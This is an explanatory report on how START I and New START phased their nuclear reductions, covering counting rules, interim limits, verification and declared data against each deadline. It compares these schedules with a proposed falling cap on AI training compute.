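# Phased Reduction Deadlines in START I and New START, and Their Use for a Falling Cap on AI Training Compute

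## What did START I and New START limit, and what is a training-compute cap?

START I and New START are expired treaties under which the United States, Russia and, in START I, three other Soviet successor states cut their strategic nuclear forces, meaning the missiles and heavy bombers built to strike from one continent to another. Each treaty gave its parties seven years to reach its final ceilings. A training-compute cap, which some researchers have proposed for artificial intelligence, would ban training any model with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. In some proposals the cap falls in steps. Anyone drafting such a schedule faces questions that the treaty negotiators also faced, such as how much time to leave between steps and how each party can tell whether the others have taken them.

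### The two treaties

US President George Bush and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed START I, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, on 31 July 1991. The Soviet Union dissolved that December, leaving strategic weapons in Russia, Belarus, Ukraine and Kazakhstan. All four joined the United States as parties to the treaty through the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992, and the treaty took effect when the five governments exchanged ratification papers in Budapest on 5 December 1994. *START I at a Glance*, by the Arms Control Association, a US research and advocacy group, reports that they completed their reductions by the December 2001 deadline and kept to the limits for another eight years.

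The next agreement, START II, was signed in 1993 but never took effect. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 set a ceiling of 2,200 warheads but let each government decide which of its warheads counted as deployed. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010. It took effect on 5 February 2011 for a ten-year term, and in February 2021 the two governments extended it by five years, the most it allowed. The dates and ceilings for New START below come from the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

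| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | 31 July 1991 | 8 April 2010 |
| Entry into force | 5 December 1994 | 5 February 2011 |
| End of the reduction period | 5 December 2001 | 5 February 2018 |
| Expiry | 5 December 2009 | 5 February 2026 |
| Delivery vehicles | 1,600 | 700 |
| Warheads | 6,000, by attribution | 1,550, as loaded on missiles, plus one per bomber |
| Launchers and bombers, deployed or not | none among the central limits | 800 |

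START I also set narrower limits within its main final ceilings. For instance, no more than 4,900 of the 6,000 warheads could be on ballistic missiles, and no more than 154 of the 1,600 delivery vehicles could be heavy land-based missiles, which only the Soviet Union possessed.

Each treaty gave the parties a reduction period of seven years to reach its central limits. The period began at entry into force, the date on which a treaty becomes binding, which can be long after signature. The gap was 40 months for START I and just under ten months for New START (calculated from the dates above). Unlike New START, START I also set interim limits, which are ceilings that bind before the reduction period ends. These applied after three years and after five.

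### What counted as one

A delivery vehicle is a deployed land-based missile, a deployed submarine-launched missile or a deployed heavy bomber, and each counts as one whatever its size. The treaties counted empty launchers differently. Under START I, a deployed launcher counted as holding a missile even when it was empty, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*. Under New START, when a country removed a missile for maintenance, neither the missile nor its launcher counted as deployed, and the country had to notify the other side within five days. This more lenient rule made it attractive to keep a reserve of empty launchers, which a government could refill quickly if it decided to break out of the treaty. New START's ceiling of 800 on all launchers and bombers, loaded or empty, kept that reserve small.

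Warheads are harder to count than missiles, because one missile can carry several and they sit out of sight under its nose cone. START I therefore treated the warhead as "not a physical object, but a unit of account", in the words of the US analysis. It attributed a set number of warheads to each type of missile, and every deployed missile of that type counted for that number even if it carried fewer. A party could remove warheads from existing multiple-warhead missiles and have the lower number count, but only up to a total of 1,250 warheads. New START ended attribution for missiles, and the parties instead counted the re-entry vehicles on each missile. A re-entry vehicle is the shell that protects a warhead on its way back through the atmosphere, and each one counted as one warhead.

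Official data for September 1990 list 308 Soviet SS-18 heavy missiles with 3,080 attributed warheads, or ten per missile. If one of these missiles carried six warheads (a hypothetical number), START I would count ten and New START would count six. Both treaties would count the missile as one delivery vehicle.

The two treaties' counting rules differ even more for bombers. Under START I, a US heavy bomber equipped with long-range cruise missiles could carry up to 20 of them, but each of the first 150 such bombers counted as only ten warheads. Under New START, every heavy bomber counted as one warhead. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that neither country keeps nuclear weapons aboard its bombers from day to day, so counting only loaded weapons would have given a total of zero and ignored the weapons stored near the runways. The negotiators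 therefore agreed to count a token one warhead per bomber.

So START I's limit of 6,000 warheads and New START's limit of 1,550 are not in the same unit. The Arms Control Association puts the drop at 74 percent, which is correct for the ceilings but a poor guide to how many weapons were dismantled. A bomber that counted as ten warheads under START I could count as one under New START without any physical change.

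Attribution had a practical advantage. Anyone who could count launchers, by satellite for example, could multiply by the number of warheads attributed to each launcher's missiles and get an upper bound on the other side's missile warheads. New START's more exact figure depended on inspectors visiting the bases to check.

### How each side could check the other

Both treaties relied on a data exchange. A memorandum attached to START I listed the numbers and locations of all strategic delivery vehicles, deployed or not, and included site diagrams of the bases, storage depots and factories that handled them. The parties had to exchange the full data every six months and notify each other of changes in between. Each party could therefore compare the other's declared total with the ceiling in force and see, well before the deadline, how much the other still had to cut.

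Both treaties used on-site inspections to check each side's declarations. In START I's first seven years, the United States carried out 335 inspections and Russia 243. New START kept the exchange of declarations and extended it to the number of warheads on individual missiles. It allowed 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten of them at operational bases, where inspectors could pick a single missile and count its re-entry vehicles. The hosts could cover the vehicles to hide their design, as long as inspectors could still count them.

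These verification measures stopped well before the treaty ended. Inspections stopped in 2020 with the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing the West's aims in the war in Ukraine, but the Kremlin pledged to respect the numerical caps. A month later a senior Russian diplomat announced that Moscow had stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces (Isachenkov, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*, 2023). For the treaty's last three years, both governments said they were observing the limits, but neither could use the treaty's verification measures to check the other.

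### After New START

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing the central limits for one year after the treaty ended if Washington did the same. The United States gave no official reply, and New START expired on 5 February 2026. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, defended the decision, arguing that a treaty with only one other nuclear power no longer made sense while China was building up without constraint. He also objected that New START left out Russia's shorter-range tactical weapons. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports his remarks and cites expert estimates of about 1,700 deployed strategic warheads on each side. That is above the treaty's limit of 1,550 but does not necessarily mean a breach, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, while analysts may count several weapons per bomber.

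On 11 February, after the treaty had ended, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Moscow would stay within the old limits for as long as the United States did. This reversed his ministry's position of the week before, as The Moscow Times noted in *Lavrov Says Russia Will Stick to Nuclear Weapons Limits if U.S. Does* (2026). Lavrov added that Russia would judge US compliance from its own daily analysis of US military policy, TASS reported in *Moratorium on exceeding New START remains as long as US complies — Lavrov*. The pledge is not binding and includes no data exchange.

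Formal talks have not followed. The Kremlin said in February that Russian and US negotiators, meeting in Abu Dhabi, had agreed on the need to begin them as soon as possible. On 1 October Putin again said he was ready. But the Russian newspaper Ведомости reports in *Рябков* (2026) that by 20 October his deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, was saying that the two sides had no two-way dialogue, only occasional meetings between senior officials on the sidelines of international events.

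The two presidents met China's Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they set no date for it, and their declaration did not mention negotiations on a reduction treaty. China has always refused three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. The day after the meeting, Ryabkov said that the summit might become a starting point, but that he saw no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or among the three (РИА Новости, *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям*, 2026). As of late November 2026, no treaty limits the two largest nuclear arsenals and no negotiation on a new one is under way.

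### Training compute and a cap on it

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts repeatedly during training as it processes data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. Training compute is easily confused with a computer's speed, which engineers measure in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a processor common in AI data centres, which performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second.

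The European Union's AI Act uses a line of 10²⁵ FLOP. Dividing that by the weekly output of one A100 gives roughly 53,000 of these chips running for a week, or about 1,000 running for a year. (This is arithmetic on Heim and Koessler's figure, and it assumes chips at full speed without a pause; a real training run would need more.)

The EU's line is a threshold, which is much milder than a cap. A company whose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents, but it may still train the model. A training-compute cap would forbid the run. Heim and Koessler support thresholds partly because training compute is easy to calculate, can be estimated before training begins, and can be checked by outsiders such as the companies that rent out the chips. They are more wary of basing firm restrictions on compute, because some high-compute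 models may pose little danger and some low-compute models may pose a lot. They would use compute as a first filter and let closer tests decide which safeguards a model needs, whereas a cap would rely on compute more heavily.

A training-compute cap would also need counting rules, as warheads did. Developers usually train a model in one very large run, called pre-training, and then refine it with further training and other techniques. Heim and Koessler would count only the large run, because refining typically adds about 1 percent to the compute, and 14 percent in the largest ordinary case they knew of. A recital of the EU AI Act would instead count the compute for everything done to improve the model before release. The choice matters more for a ban than for a reporting duty, because refinements after pre-training can, according to estimates Heim and Koessler cite, improve a model as much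 as multiplying its training compute by five to twenty would. Their percentages date from 2024, so the drafters of a cap would have to check whether they still hold for later models.

A cap might have to fall because of algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute. Models have become more capable through both larger training runs and better methods. A fixed cap limits only the size of the runs, so the most capable model a developer may lawfully train still gets better every year.

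Effective compute is a way to put this in figures. It is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

If the cap is 10²⁵ FLOP and methods then become twice as efficient (an invented figure), a run at the cap delivers what 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have delivered on the reference date. To hold effective compute constant, the cap has to fall to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and in general to its original value divided by the efficiency gain. START I's ceilings came down so that forces would shrink, whereas a compute cap would have to come down just to keep permitted capability from rising, and faster to reduce it.

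Heim and Koessler think a compute threshold could need to move either up or down over time. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Evidence that models just above the threshold are fairly harmless would be a reason to raise it, and so is cheaper computing, which brings more small developers under rules meant for the largest. The concern about small developers is a weaker reason to raise a cap, because a cap is meant to stop dangerous runs whoever carries them out. Evidence that models are fairly harmless applies to a cap as much as to a threshold.

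Limiting effective compute directly would not easily solve the problem either. Heim and Koessler rate it a better proxy for risk than raw training compute but much harder to measure. An inspector can count chips and hours, but the efficiency gain is an estimate about the state of a whole research field, and governments with different interests would have to agree on that estimate.

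## How was START I's seven-year schedule built?

Article II of START I divides the seven-year reduction period into three phases, ending 36, 60 and 84 months after entry into force, and sets ceilings for the end of each phase. The ceilings in the table below come from the treaty text in the State Department's *START Treaty*. The starting figures are official data for 1 September 1990 from the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*.

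| | US, 1990 | USSR, 1990 | After 36 months | After 60 months | After 84 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicles | 2,246 | 2,500 | 2,100 | 1,900 | 1,600 |
| Attributed warheads, total | 10,563 | 10,271 | 9,150 | 7,950 | 6,000 |
| Attributed warheads on ballistic missiles | 8,210 | 9,416 | 8,050 | 6,750 | 4,900 |
| Heavy missiles | none | 308 | no limit | no limit | 154 |
| Warheads on heavy missiles | none | 3,080 | no limit | no limit | 1,540 |
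| Warheads on mobile land-based missiles | within final limit | within final limit | no limit | no limit | 1,100 |
| Throw-weight (tonnes) | 2,361 | 6,626 | no limit | no limit | 3,600 |

Throw-weight is the payload that a missile can carry, and the treaty limited the sum for all of a party's deployed ballistic missiles.

Both sides had the same ceilings but different starting points. To reach the final limits from the 1990 figures, the Soviet Union had to cut its delivery vehicles by 36 percent and the United States by 29 percent. For missile warheads, the Soviet cut was 48 percent and the US cut 40 percent. For all attributed warheads, the cuts were almost equal, at 42 percent for the Soviet Union and 43 percent for the United States. The US analysis therefore warns against describing the treaty by any single percentage.

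The phases were counted from entry into force and ended on 5 December of 1997, 1999 and 2001. If they had been counted from signature, the first would have ended in July 1994, before the treaty was binding. A schedule of fixed calendar dates would have had the same weakness.

### "And thereafter"

Article II required each party to be at or below the first set of ceilings "no later than 36 months after entry into force of this Treaty, and thereafter". The 60-month deadline is also followed by "and thereafter". The line on the third phase lacks the phrase, but it refers back to the final limits in the article's opening paragraph, which includes it.

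Without "and thereafter", a government might have argued that it had to meet the number only on the day of the deadline. The phrase kept each interim limit in force until a lower one replaced it. For example, a party that had come down to 9,000 attributed warheads by month 36 (an invented figure) could have gone back up to 9,150 during the second phase, but no higher, and would have needed to have no more than 7,950 by month 60.

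Article II did not regulate the pace of reductions within a phase, so a party could do nothing for 35 months and make all its cuts in the 36th. It also set no ceiling on the three totals before month 36, so a party's forces could in principle have grown first.

The ceilings also applied to net totals. Both governments could keep modernizing and replacing their weapons except where the treaty specifically prohibited it, but new weapons counted toward the ceilings. Article III specified when a new weapon began to count. The launchers on a new submarine counted as loaded from the day the submarine was first launched. A new missile silo counted once the builders had finished digging and pouring the concrete, or 12 months after digging began, whichever came first. A government that built new weapons during the reduction period therefore had to retire more old ones than the table suggests.

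Similar rules governed when a weapon stopped counting. A bomber converted to another category changed status only when the other side finished inspecting it or, if there was no inspection, when the 20-day inspection period expired. A conversion finished just before a deadline could therefore be too late to meet it.

### How fast the cuts had to be

The yearly rate for each phase is the required cut divided by the number of years in the phase. For US warheads in the first phase, that is (10,563 − 9,150) ÷ 3 = 471 a year. The other figures below are calculated the same way from the official data and the ceilings. None of these results are official numbers, and they all assume that a party starts from its 1990 total and is exactly at the ceiling when each phase ends.

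| Cut required per year | Phase 1 (3 years) | Phase 2 (2 years) | Phase 3 (2 years) | Average over 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US attributed warheads | 471 | 600 | 975 | 652 |
| Soviet attributed warheads | 374 | 600 | 975 | 610 |
| US missile warheads | 53 | 650 | 925 | 473 |
| Soviet missile warheads | 455 | 650 | 925 | 645 |
| US delivery vehicles | 49 | 100 | 150 | 92 |
| Soviet delivery vehicles | 133 | 100 | 150 | 129 |

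In every row, the yearly cut is largest in the last phase. For all attributed warheads, the yearly cut in the last phase is about twice that in the first phase for the United States and 2.6 times for the Soviet Union. The last two years account for 43 percent of the total US warhead cut and 46 percent of the Soviet one. If the US cuts had been spread evenly over seven years, the ceiling would have been about 8,600 warheads after three years and 7,300 after five, instead of 9,150 and 7,950.

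The schedule was designed around these rates, but they are not observed rates of reduction. The 1990 data predate entry into force by more than four years, and the parties were due to update them 30 days after the treaty took effect. Both arsenals changed in the meantime. In November 1991 Secretary of State James Baker sent the treaty to President Bush with the State Department's *Letter of Submittal* (1991), which noted that the United States would speed up the elimination of some land-based missiles once START was ratified. The US military began removing its Minuteman II missiles in July 1992, according to the *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) Chronology* compiled by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a US research group. A party that was already below 9,150 warheads in December 1994 did not have to cut any to meet that ceiling in the first phase. The data exchanges are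 the place to check how far below the limits the parties actually were.

As the US row for missile warheads shows, Article II required the United States to remove only 160 missile warheads in the first three years, out of a total cut of 3,310. The ceiling on all attributed warheads, 9,150 by month 36, was much stricter. In 1990 the United States had 10,563 attributed warheads, 8,210 on missiles and 2,353 on bombers, so it had to cut 1,413 in total to meet that ceiling. It could choose whether to cut bombers or missiles first, but if it kept all its bomber warheads, it would have to reduce its missile warheads to 6,797.

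The Soviet Union had less choice, because only 855 of its warheads were attributed to bombers. Reducing its missile warheads to the first interim limit of 8,050 would have left it with 8,905 warheads in all, below the overall limit of 9,150. Meeting the missile warhead limits at 60 and 84 months would also have met the overall limits, if the bomber force stayed as it was in 1990. The limit on missile warheads therefore determined how fast the Soviet Union had to make cuts, and the table's figure of 374 warheads a year understates the cuts it had to make in the first phase.

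### Limits without an interim level

Article II set no interim levels for mobile missiles (land-based missiles carried on road vehicles or trains), throw-weight or heavy missiles. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text* explains that neither side had more than the permitted 1,100 warheads on mobile missiles when the treaty was signed. That limit therefore required no reductions to phase in, and it left room for growth.

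The same document notes that throw-weight had no interim limits but gives no reason. Only the Soviet Union had to cut its throw-weight, by 46 percent, since the US total of 2,361 tonnes was already well under the ceiling of 3,600. One possible reason is that an interim limit would have added little, because Soviet throw-weight would fall anyway as the Soviet Union retired missiles to meet the other interim limits, especially if it retired heavy ones. This is a guess, and a party could have met those limits by retiring its lighter missiles first and leaving most of the throw-weight reduction until the end.

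The negotiators put the schedule for heavy missiles outside the treaty. The 308 Soviet SS-18s, with ten attributed warheads each, accounted for about a third of all Soviet missile warheads. Under Article II alone, Moscow could have kept all of them until the last phase, because it had to remove 2,666 missile warheads by month 60 and had 6,336 on other types of missile (both figures are calculated from the 1990 data).

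An exchange of letters closed this gap. On 30 July 1991, the day before the signing, the head of the Soviet delegation, Youri Nazarkin, wrote to his US counterpart, Linton Brooks. He formally assured Brooks that the Soviet Union would reduce its heavy missiles and their launchers "evenly during all phases", by at least 22 a year, until it reached the treaty's limits (Nazarkin and Bessmertnykh, 1991, *Letters Signed by U.S. and Soviet Representatives*). Brooks accepted the same day. His reply provided that the two letters would form an agreement, which would take effect with the treaty and last as long as it did.

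At the minimum rate of 22 launchers a year, seven years of reductions eliminate exactly 154 of the 308 launchers and leave 154. The number of launchers falls as follows.

| End of year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy missile launchers | 308 | 286 | 264 | 242 | 220 | 198 | 176 | 154 |

The annual minimum would thus have left the Soviet Union with at most 242 heavy missiles, carrying 2,420 warheads, at the end of the first phase and 198, carrying 1,980, at the end of the second. These were in effect interim limits, although Article II did not contain them. Meeting the minimum would also have contributed 220 warheads a year to the other cuts, nearly half of the 455 missile warheads a year that the Soviet Union had to give up in the first phase and about a quarter of the 925 a year in the last.

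Unlike the interim limits, which capped how many launchers the Soviet Union could keep, this annual duty fixed how many it had to destroy each year. Destroying extra launchers early left fewer for the end of the schedule, but did not allow a pause in between. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of Letters Exchanged by the Heads of Delegation*, which FAS keeps online, gives the example of a party that eliminates 30 launchers in the first year. That party must still eliminate 22 in the second year and in each later year until the total reaches 154. At that pace, 14 launchers would be left for year seven.

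The letters also required the Soviet Union to destroy the launchers physically rather than convert them to another use, because a converted silo might later have been turned back into one for heavy missiles. The treaty allowed the Soviet Union, within limits, to count fewer warheads by removing them from other types of missile, but the US fact sheet in FAS's *START* (1991) notes that it ruled this out for heavy missiles. Every step from 3,080 warheads to 1,540 therefore had to come from destroying launchers. The Soviet Union could still modernize and test the missiles it kept.

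The US analysis of the letters attributes the use of letters, instead of treaty text, to "Soviet domestic political considerations". This had a cost in clarity. Nazarkin's letter described its contents as statements of official positions, while the other letters exchanged in Moscow spoke plainly of agreements, so it was unclear whether the promise was legally binding. The Soviet foreign minister, Alexander Bessmertnykh, had to write separately to Baker to confirm that it was. (His letter bears only the date "July 1991", and the two US analyses disagree on whether he signed it on the 30th or the 31st.)

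### How the negotiators arrived at the schedule

When the negotiations opened in Geneva on 29 June 1982, the United States proposed making the cuts in two stages divided by type of weapon, though the form of the stages later changed. The first stage would have cut each side to 5,000 warheads on 850 ballistic missiles, leaving bombers and other strategic systems for the second. This order would have put the heavier burden on the Soviet Union first, because it had most of its warheads on missiles while the United States relied more on bombers, as the 1990 data still show.

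The Soviet side suspended the talks in December 1983, after NATO had deployed new intermediate-range missiles in Western Europe, and they resumed in March 1985. That November Reagan and Gorbachev endorsed the principle of halving their nuclear arms. On 29 May 1986 the Soviet delegation offered "interim" reductions towards this, to 1,600 delivery vehicles and 8,000 warheads. In return, both sides would promise not to withdraw for 15 to 20 years from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the 1972 agreement that restricted missile defences. In the autumn the United States revised its own proposals to allow for interim steps. It suggested 1,600 delivery vehicles and 7,500 warheads on ballistic missiles and air-launched cruise missiles, but said it still preferred to go straight to a 50 percent cut. At Reykjavik in October 1986 the two leaders agreed on 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads,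 but Reagan refused the curbs on his missile defence programme that Gorbachev demanded in exchange. The proposals and the Reykjavik figures come from the FAS chronology.

START I's interim limits were steps toward a final number that the treaty had already fixed. The "interim" offers of 1986 were instead for a smaller cut that the two sides could agree on while the larger one remained out of reach.

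The seven-year period dates from the following spring. For the round that began on 5 May 1987, US negotiators had instructions, now in the Reagan Library, to propose a reduction schedule of seven years after entry into force. The US had previously wanted the reductions completed by the end of a fixed calendar year. According to the instructions, the change was meant to ease Soviet concerns about restructuring their forces. The instructions do not specify these concerns, but Moscow may have wanted time because it faced larger cuts in missiles. Reagan's statement announcing the draft treaty on 8 May, published by the Reagan Library (1987), gives the same seven-year period.

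The same instructions also tied the schedule to the parallel talks on missile defence. The United States was prepared to promise that, through 1994, it would not leave the ABM Treaty to deploy defences the treaty prohibited. One condition was that the START reductions went ahead on schedule. If START took effect in 1988 or later, its seven-year deadline would fall in 1995 or later, after the promise had expired. An earlier marker would have been useful for judging whether the reductions were on schedule. This is an inference from the dates, and the item on the reduction schedule mentions no such markers.

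By the Washington summit of December 1987, the two sides had settled most of the final numbers. The division into three phases came at the next Washington summit, where Bush and Gorbachev announced in a joint statement of 1 June 1990 that reductions would take place over seven years, with "specific, equal interim levels" at the end of each phase (Bush Library, 1990). The statement gave no figures for these levels and no dates for the first two phases. The treaty that the presidents signed fourteen months later included both.

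The negotiators chose equal interim levels, which put the two sides under identical ceilings at month 36, four years before the final deadline. As a result, the Soviet Union had to retire 400 delivery vehicles in the first phase and the United States 146. The negotiators could instead have had each side cut the same percentage of its own forces in each phase, which would have spread the work more evenly over time for both but left their ceilings unequal until the end.

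The presidents had hoped to have the treaty ready by the end of 1990. In early 1991, after the Gulf War and with the Soviet economy in steep decline, Bush told his team to "sprint" for an agreement before a summer summit in Moscow, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian. The negotiators finished on 29 July, two days before the signing.

There is a documented reason for the seven years, at least on the US side. The 1990 joint statement, Baker's letter and the US article-by-article analysis all describe the three phases, but none explains why there were three, why the first was longer than the others, or why the last was the steepest. No explanation by a negotiator or the Senate has turned up either. Leaving the fastest cuts until the end would fit the wish to give the Soviet Union time to reorganize, but it also made the first years easier for the United States, and it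 may simply have been what both delegations could accept. The Office of the Historian's volume of documents on the last years of the talks is the most likely place to find a better answer.

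## Were START I's deadlines met, and did they force cuts?

The parties met all three of START I's deadlines. In 1997 they were far below the first set of limits. In December 2001, when the final limits took effect, the United States was 51 warheads under the limit of 6,000, and Russia was six under the limit on missile warheads. Slack is the gap between a limit and a party's declared number. A party with a lot of slack had already cut further than the treaty required, so the limit was not forcing its cuts at that point.

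The table gives each side's declared forces, with the slack in brackets. A minus sign means the side was still above the limit. "Successors" means Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine together.

| | Dec 1994, against first limits | July 1997, against first limits | Jan 2000, against second limits | Dec 2001, against final limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Delivery vehicles: limit** | 2,100 | 2,100 | 1,900 | 1,600 |
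| United States | 1,838 (262) | 1,505 (595) | 1,451 (449) | 1,238 (362) |
| Successors | 1,956 (144) | 1,644 (456) | 1,397 (503) | 1,136 (464) |
| **Attributed warheads: limit** | 9,150 | 9,150 | 7,950 | 6,000 |
| United States | 8,824 (326) | 7,957 (1,193) | 7,763 (187) | 5,949 (51) |
| Successors | 9,568 (−418) | 7,946 (1,204) | 6,998 (952) | 5,518 (482) |
| **Missile warheads: limit** | 8,050 | 8,050 | 6,750 | 4,900 |
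| United States | 6,793 (1,257) | 6,176 (1,874) | 6,185 (565) | 4,812 (88) |
| Successors | 8,638 (−588) | 7,024 (1,026) | 6,146 (604) | 4,894 (6) |

The figures for declared forces are official, except those for delivery vehicles in January 2000, and the slack is calculated from these figures. The figures for December 1994 and the US figures for December 2001 come from the State Department's *START Treaty Final Reductions* (2001). Those for July 1997 come from the State Department's announcement that the parties had completed the first phase.

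The data closest to the second deadline are from 31 January 2000, eight weeks after it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Soviet/Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* lists the number of warheads for each type of weapon, but not the number of missiles or bombers. Dividing each type's warheads by the number attributed to one missile or bomber gives the delivery vehicles in the table. The same method, applied to the July 1997 list in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Soviet/Russian Strategic Forces*, reproduces the successors' official total of 1,644.

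The treaty barred the State Department from releasing the Soviet successor states' final data for December 2001 until April 2002, so the department could only project their forces at 1,140 delivery vehicles and 5,520 warheads, including exactly 4,900 on ballistic missiles. The Russian Foreign Ministry soon gave the actual totals as 1,136 delivery vehicles and 5,518 warheads, which Disarmament Diplomacy's *START I Implementation Complete* (2002) reprints. According to the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, Russia's treaty declaration for 1 January 2002 listed 3,150 warheads on land-based missiles and 1,744 on submarine missiles, for a total of 4,894.

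### Why the first deadline was easy

The United States was below all three first-phase limits on the day the treaty took effect, so that phase required no cuts from it. It had already made 38 percent of the warhead cuts and 63 percent of the delivery vehicle cuts needed to go from its levels in the 1990 data to the final ceilings. The Soviet side had made 16 percent and 60 percent, respectively.

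This early lead came from the forty months between signature and entry into force. The parties had expected the treaty to take effect within a few months, according to FAS's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I)*, and both began eliminating missiles, launchers and bombers ahead of that date. The Soviet collapse then delayed ratification, but the eliminations continued. In April 1993 President Bill Clinton announced a faster timetable for the US cuts, which the FAS chronology describes as an effort to build a security partnership with Russia and the other former Soviet republics. The US military finished removing its Minuteman II missiles in May 1995.

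Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Arms Reductions Roll On* (1996) reported that by late 1996 the United States had removed the missiles from every launcher it planned to eliminate under START I and had retired every bomber it planned to scrap. Many of these weapons still counted toward the treaty's limits because START I treated an empty launcher as loaded, so the declared totals fell later than the forces that were ready to fire.

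The magazine also reported that the United States had completed 54 percent of its required warhead cuts since the treaty entered into force, against 39 percent for the successors. But those percentages match cuts counted from the 1990 data. Counted from entry into force in December 1994, the shares were about 25 percent for the United States and 28 percent for the successors, so the successors were slightly ahead.

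Unlike the United States, the four Soviet successor states had to make cuts in the first phase. They were required to remove 588 missile warheads in three years, and they removed 1,614 by July 1997. The numerical limits explain little of this. In letters to President Bush in May 1992, the leaders of Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had promised to eliminate all the strategic weapons on their territories within the seven-year reduction period, and by July 1997 Belarus and Kazakhstan had none left to declare. Some of their weapons were moved rather than eliminated. Belarus, for example, sent its last 16 SS-25 mobile missiles to Russia in November 1996. Such transfers didn't change the successors' combined total, which fell only when one of the four governments eliminated a weapon.

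An earlier entry into force would have made the schedule much tighter. If the treaty had taken effect at the end of 1991 and both sides had cut at the pace they actually did, the successors would have missed the first deadline, at the end of 1994, by 418 warheads. Both sides would have been far above 6,000 at the final deadline in late 1998, since their totals in January 1999 were 7,958 and 7,362. However, earlier deadlines might well have made both sides move faster.

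### How the totals moved between deadlines

The US cuts included a long pause that the totals at the deadlines don't show. This table gives attributed warheads at more dates, with the interim or final limit in force at each.

| | United States | Successors | Of which Ukraine | Limit in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1994 | 8,824 | 9,568 | | none |
| Mid-1996 | 8,106 | 8,586 | | none |
| July 1997 | 7,957 | 7,946 | 1,196 | none |
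| January 1998 | 7,986 | 7,612 | 932 | 9,150 |
| July 1998 | 7,982 | 7,540 | 866 | 9,150 |
| January 1999 | 7,958 | 7,362 | 784 | 9,150 |
| July 1999 | 7,815 | 7,274 | 728 | 9,150 |
| January 2000 | 7,763 | 6,998 | 526 | 7,950 |
| July 2001 | 7,013 | 5,988 | 130 | 7,950 |
| December 2001 | 5,949 | 5,518 | 0 | 6,000 |

The 1998 figures come from the Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Soviet/Russian Strategic Forces* (1998) and, for July, from its *U.S. and Soviet/Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*. The State Department's *START I Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1999) covers January 1999, and Cordesman's *Concepts of Arms Control II* (2000) reprints the official data for July 1999. The July 2001 row is from the Bureau of Arms Control's *START I Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2001).

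In July 1997, 29 months before START I's second limit of 7,950 warheads took effect, the United States and the Soviet successor states were each within seven warheads of it. The successor states' total kept falling, while the US total stayed between 7,957 and 7,986 for the next 18 months. In January 1999, eleven months before the limit took effect, the US total was eight warheads above it.

The second deadline therefore required almost nothing from the United States. The country got below the limit of 7,950 total warheads in the first half of 1999 by reducing its bomber warheads from 1,731 to 1,588, and left its missile warheads at 6,227. Its missile warheads had risen by 51 since July 1997, as it declared 35 more Minuteman III missiles while the last Minuteman IIs were being removed from the count. The treaty allowed this because the first limit on missile warheads was 8,050.

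The US government could have paused because it was content to wait for the next deadline. The pause could also have come from the order of the demolition work, since the US began destroying Minuteman III silos only in October 1999, according to the FAS chronology. The declared totals are consistent with both explanations.

Between July 1997 and January 2000, the Soviet successor states' total fell by 948 warheads. Ukraine accounted for 670 of these and Russia for the other 278. Ukraine's warheads had all gone to Russia by 1996, but they still counted toward Ukraine's total until it destroyed the missiles, silos and bombers that had carried them.

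The limit on delivery vehicles stopped mattering much sooner. The United States was already below the final ceiling of 1,600 in July 1997, and the successors were at about 1,594 in January 1998 (calculated from their warheads by type). For the last four years of the reduction period, only the warhead ceilings could still force cuts.

### The last four months

In December 2000, a year before the deadline, NAPSNet Weekly Report's *NAPSNET Weekly FLASH Update 18 December, 2000* (2000) relayed a count of 7,519 US warheads. At the end of July 2001, with four months left, the official total was 7,013, including 5,695 on missiles. These counts were 1,013 above the overall limit and 795 above the missile limit.

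It removed 1,064 warheads from its count in the last four months of the 84-month reduction period, which ended on 5 December. That was 37 percent of all the warheads it cut under the treaty.

The number of delivery vehicles fell much less over those four months, from 1,299 to 1,238. No US missile counted for more than ten warheads, so even if all 61 vehicles had been ten-warhead missiles, they would account for only 610 of the 883 missile warheads that left the count. At least 273 must have come off missiles that stayed in service, a practice known as downloading. According to Cordesman's summary of the treaty, the United States could download the three-warhead Minuteman III by one or two warheads. Removing warheads from a missile is much faster than demolishing a silo, which helps to explain how the warhead total could fall so quickly.

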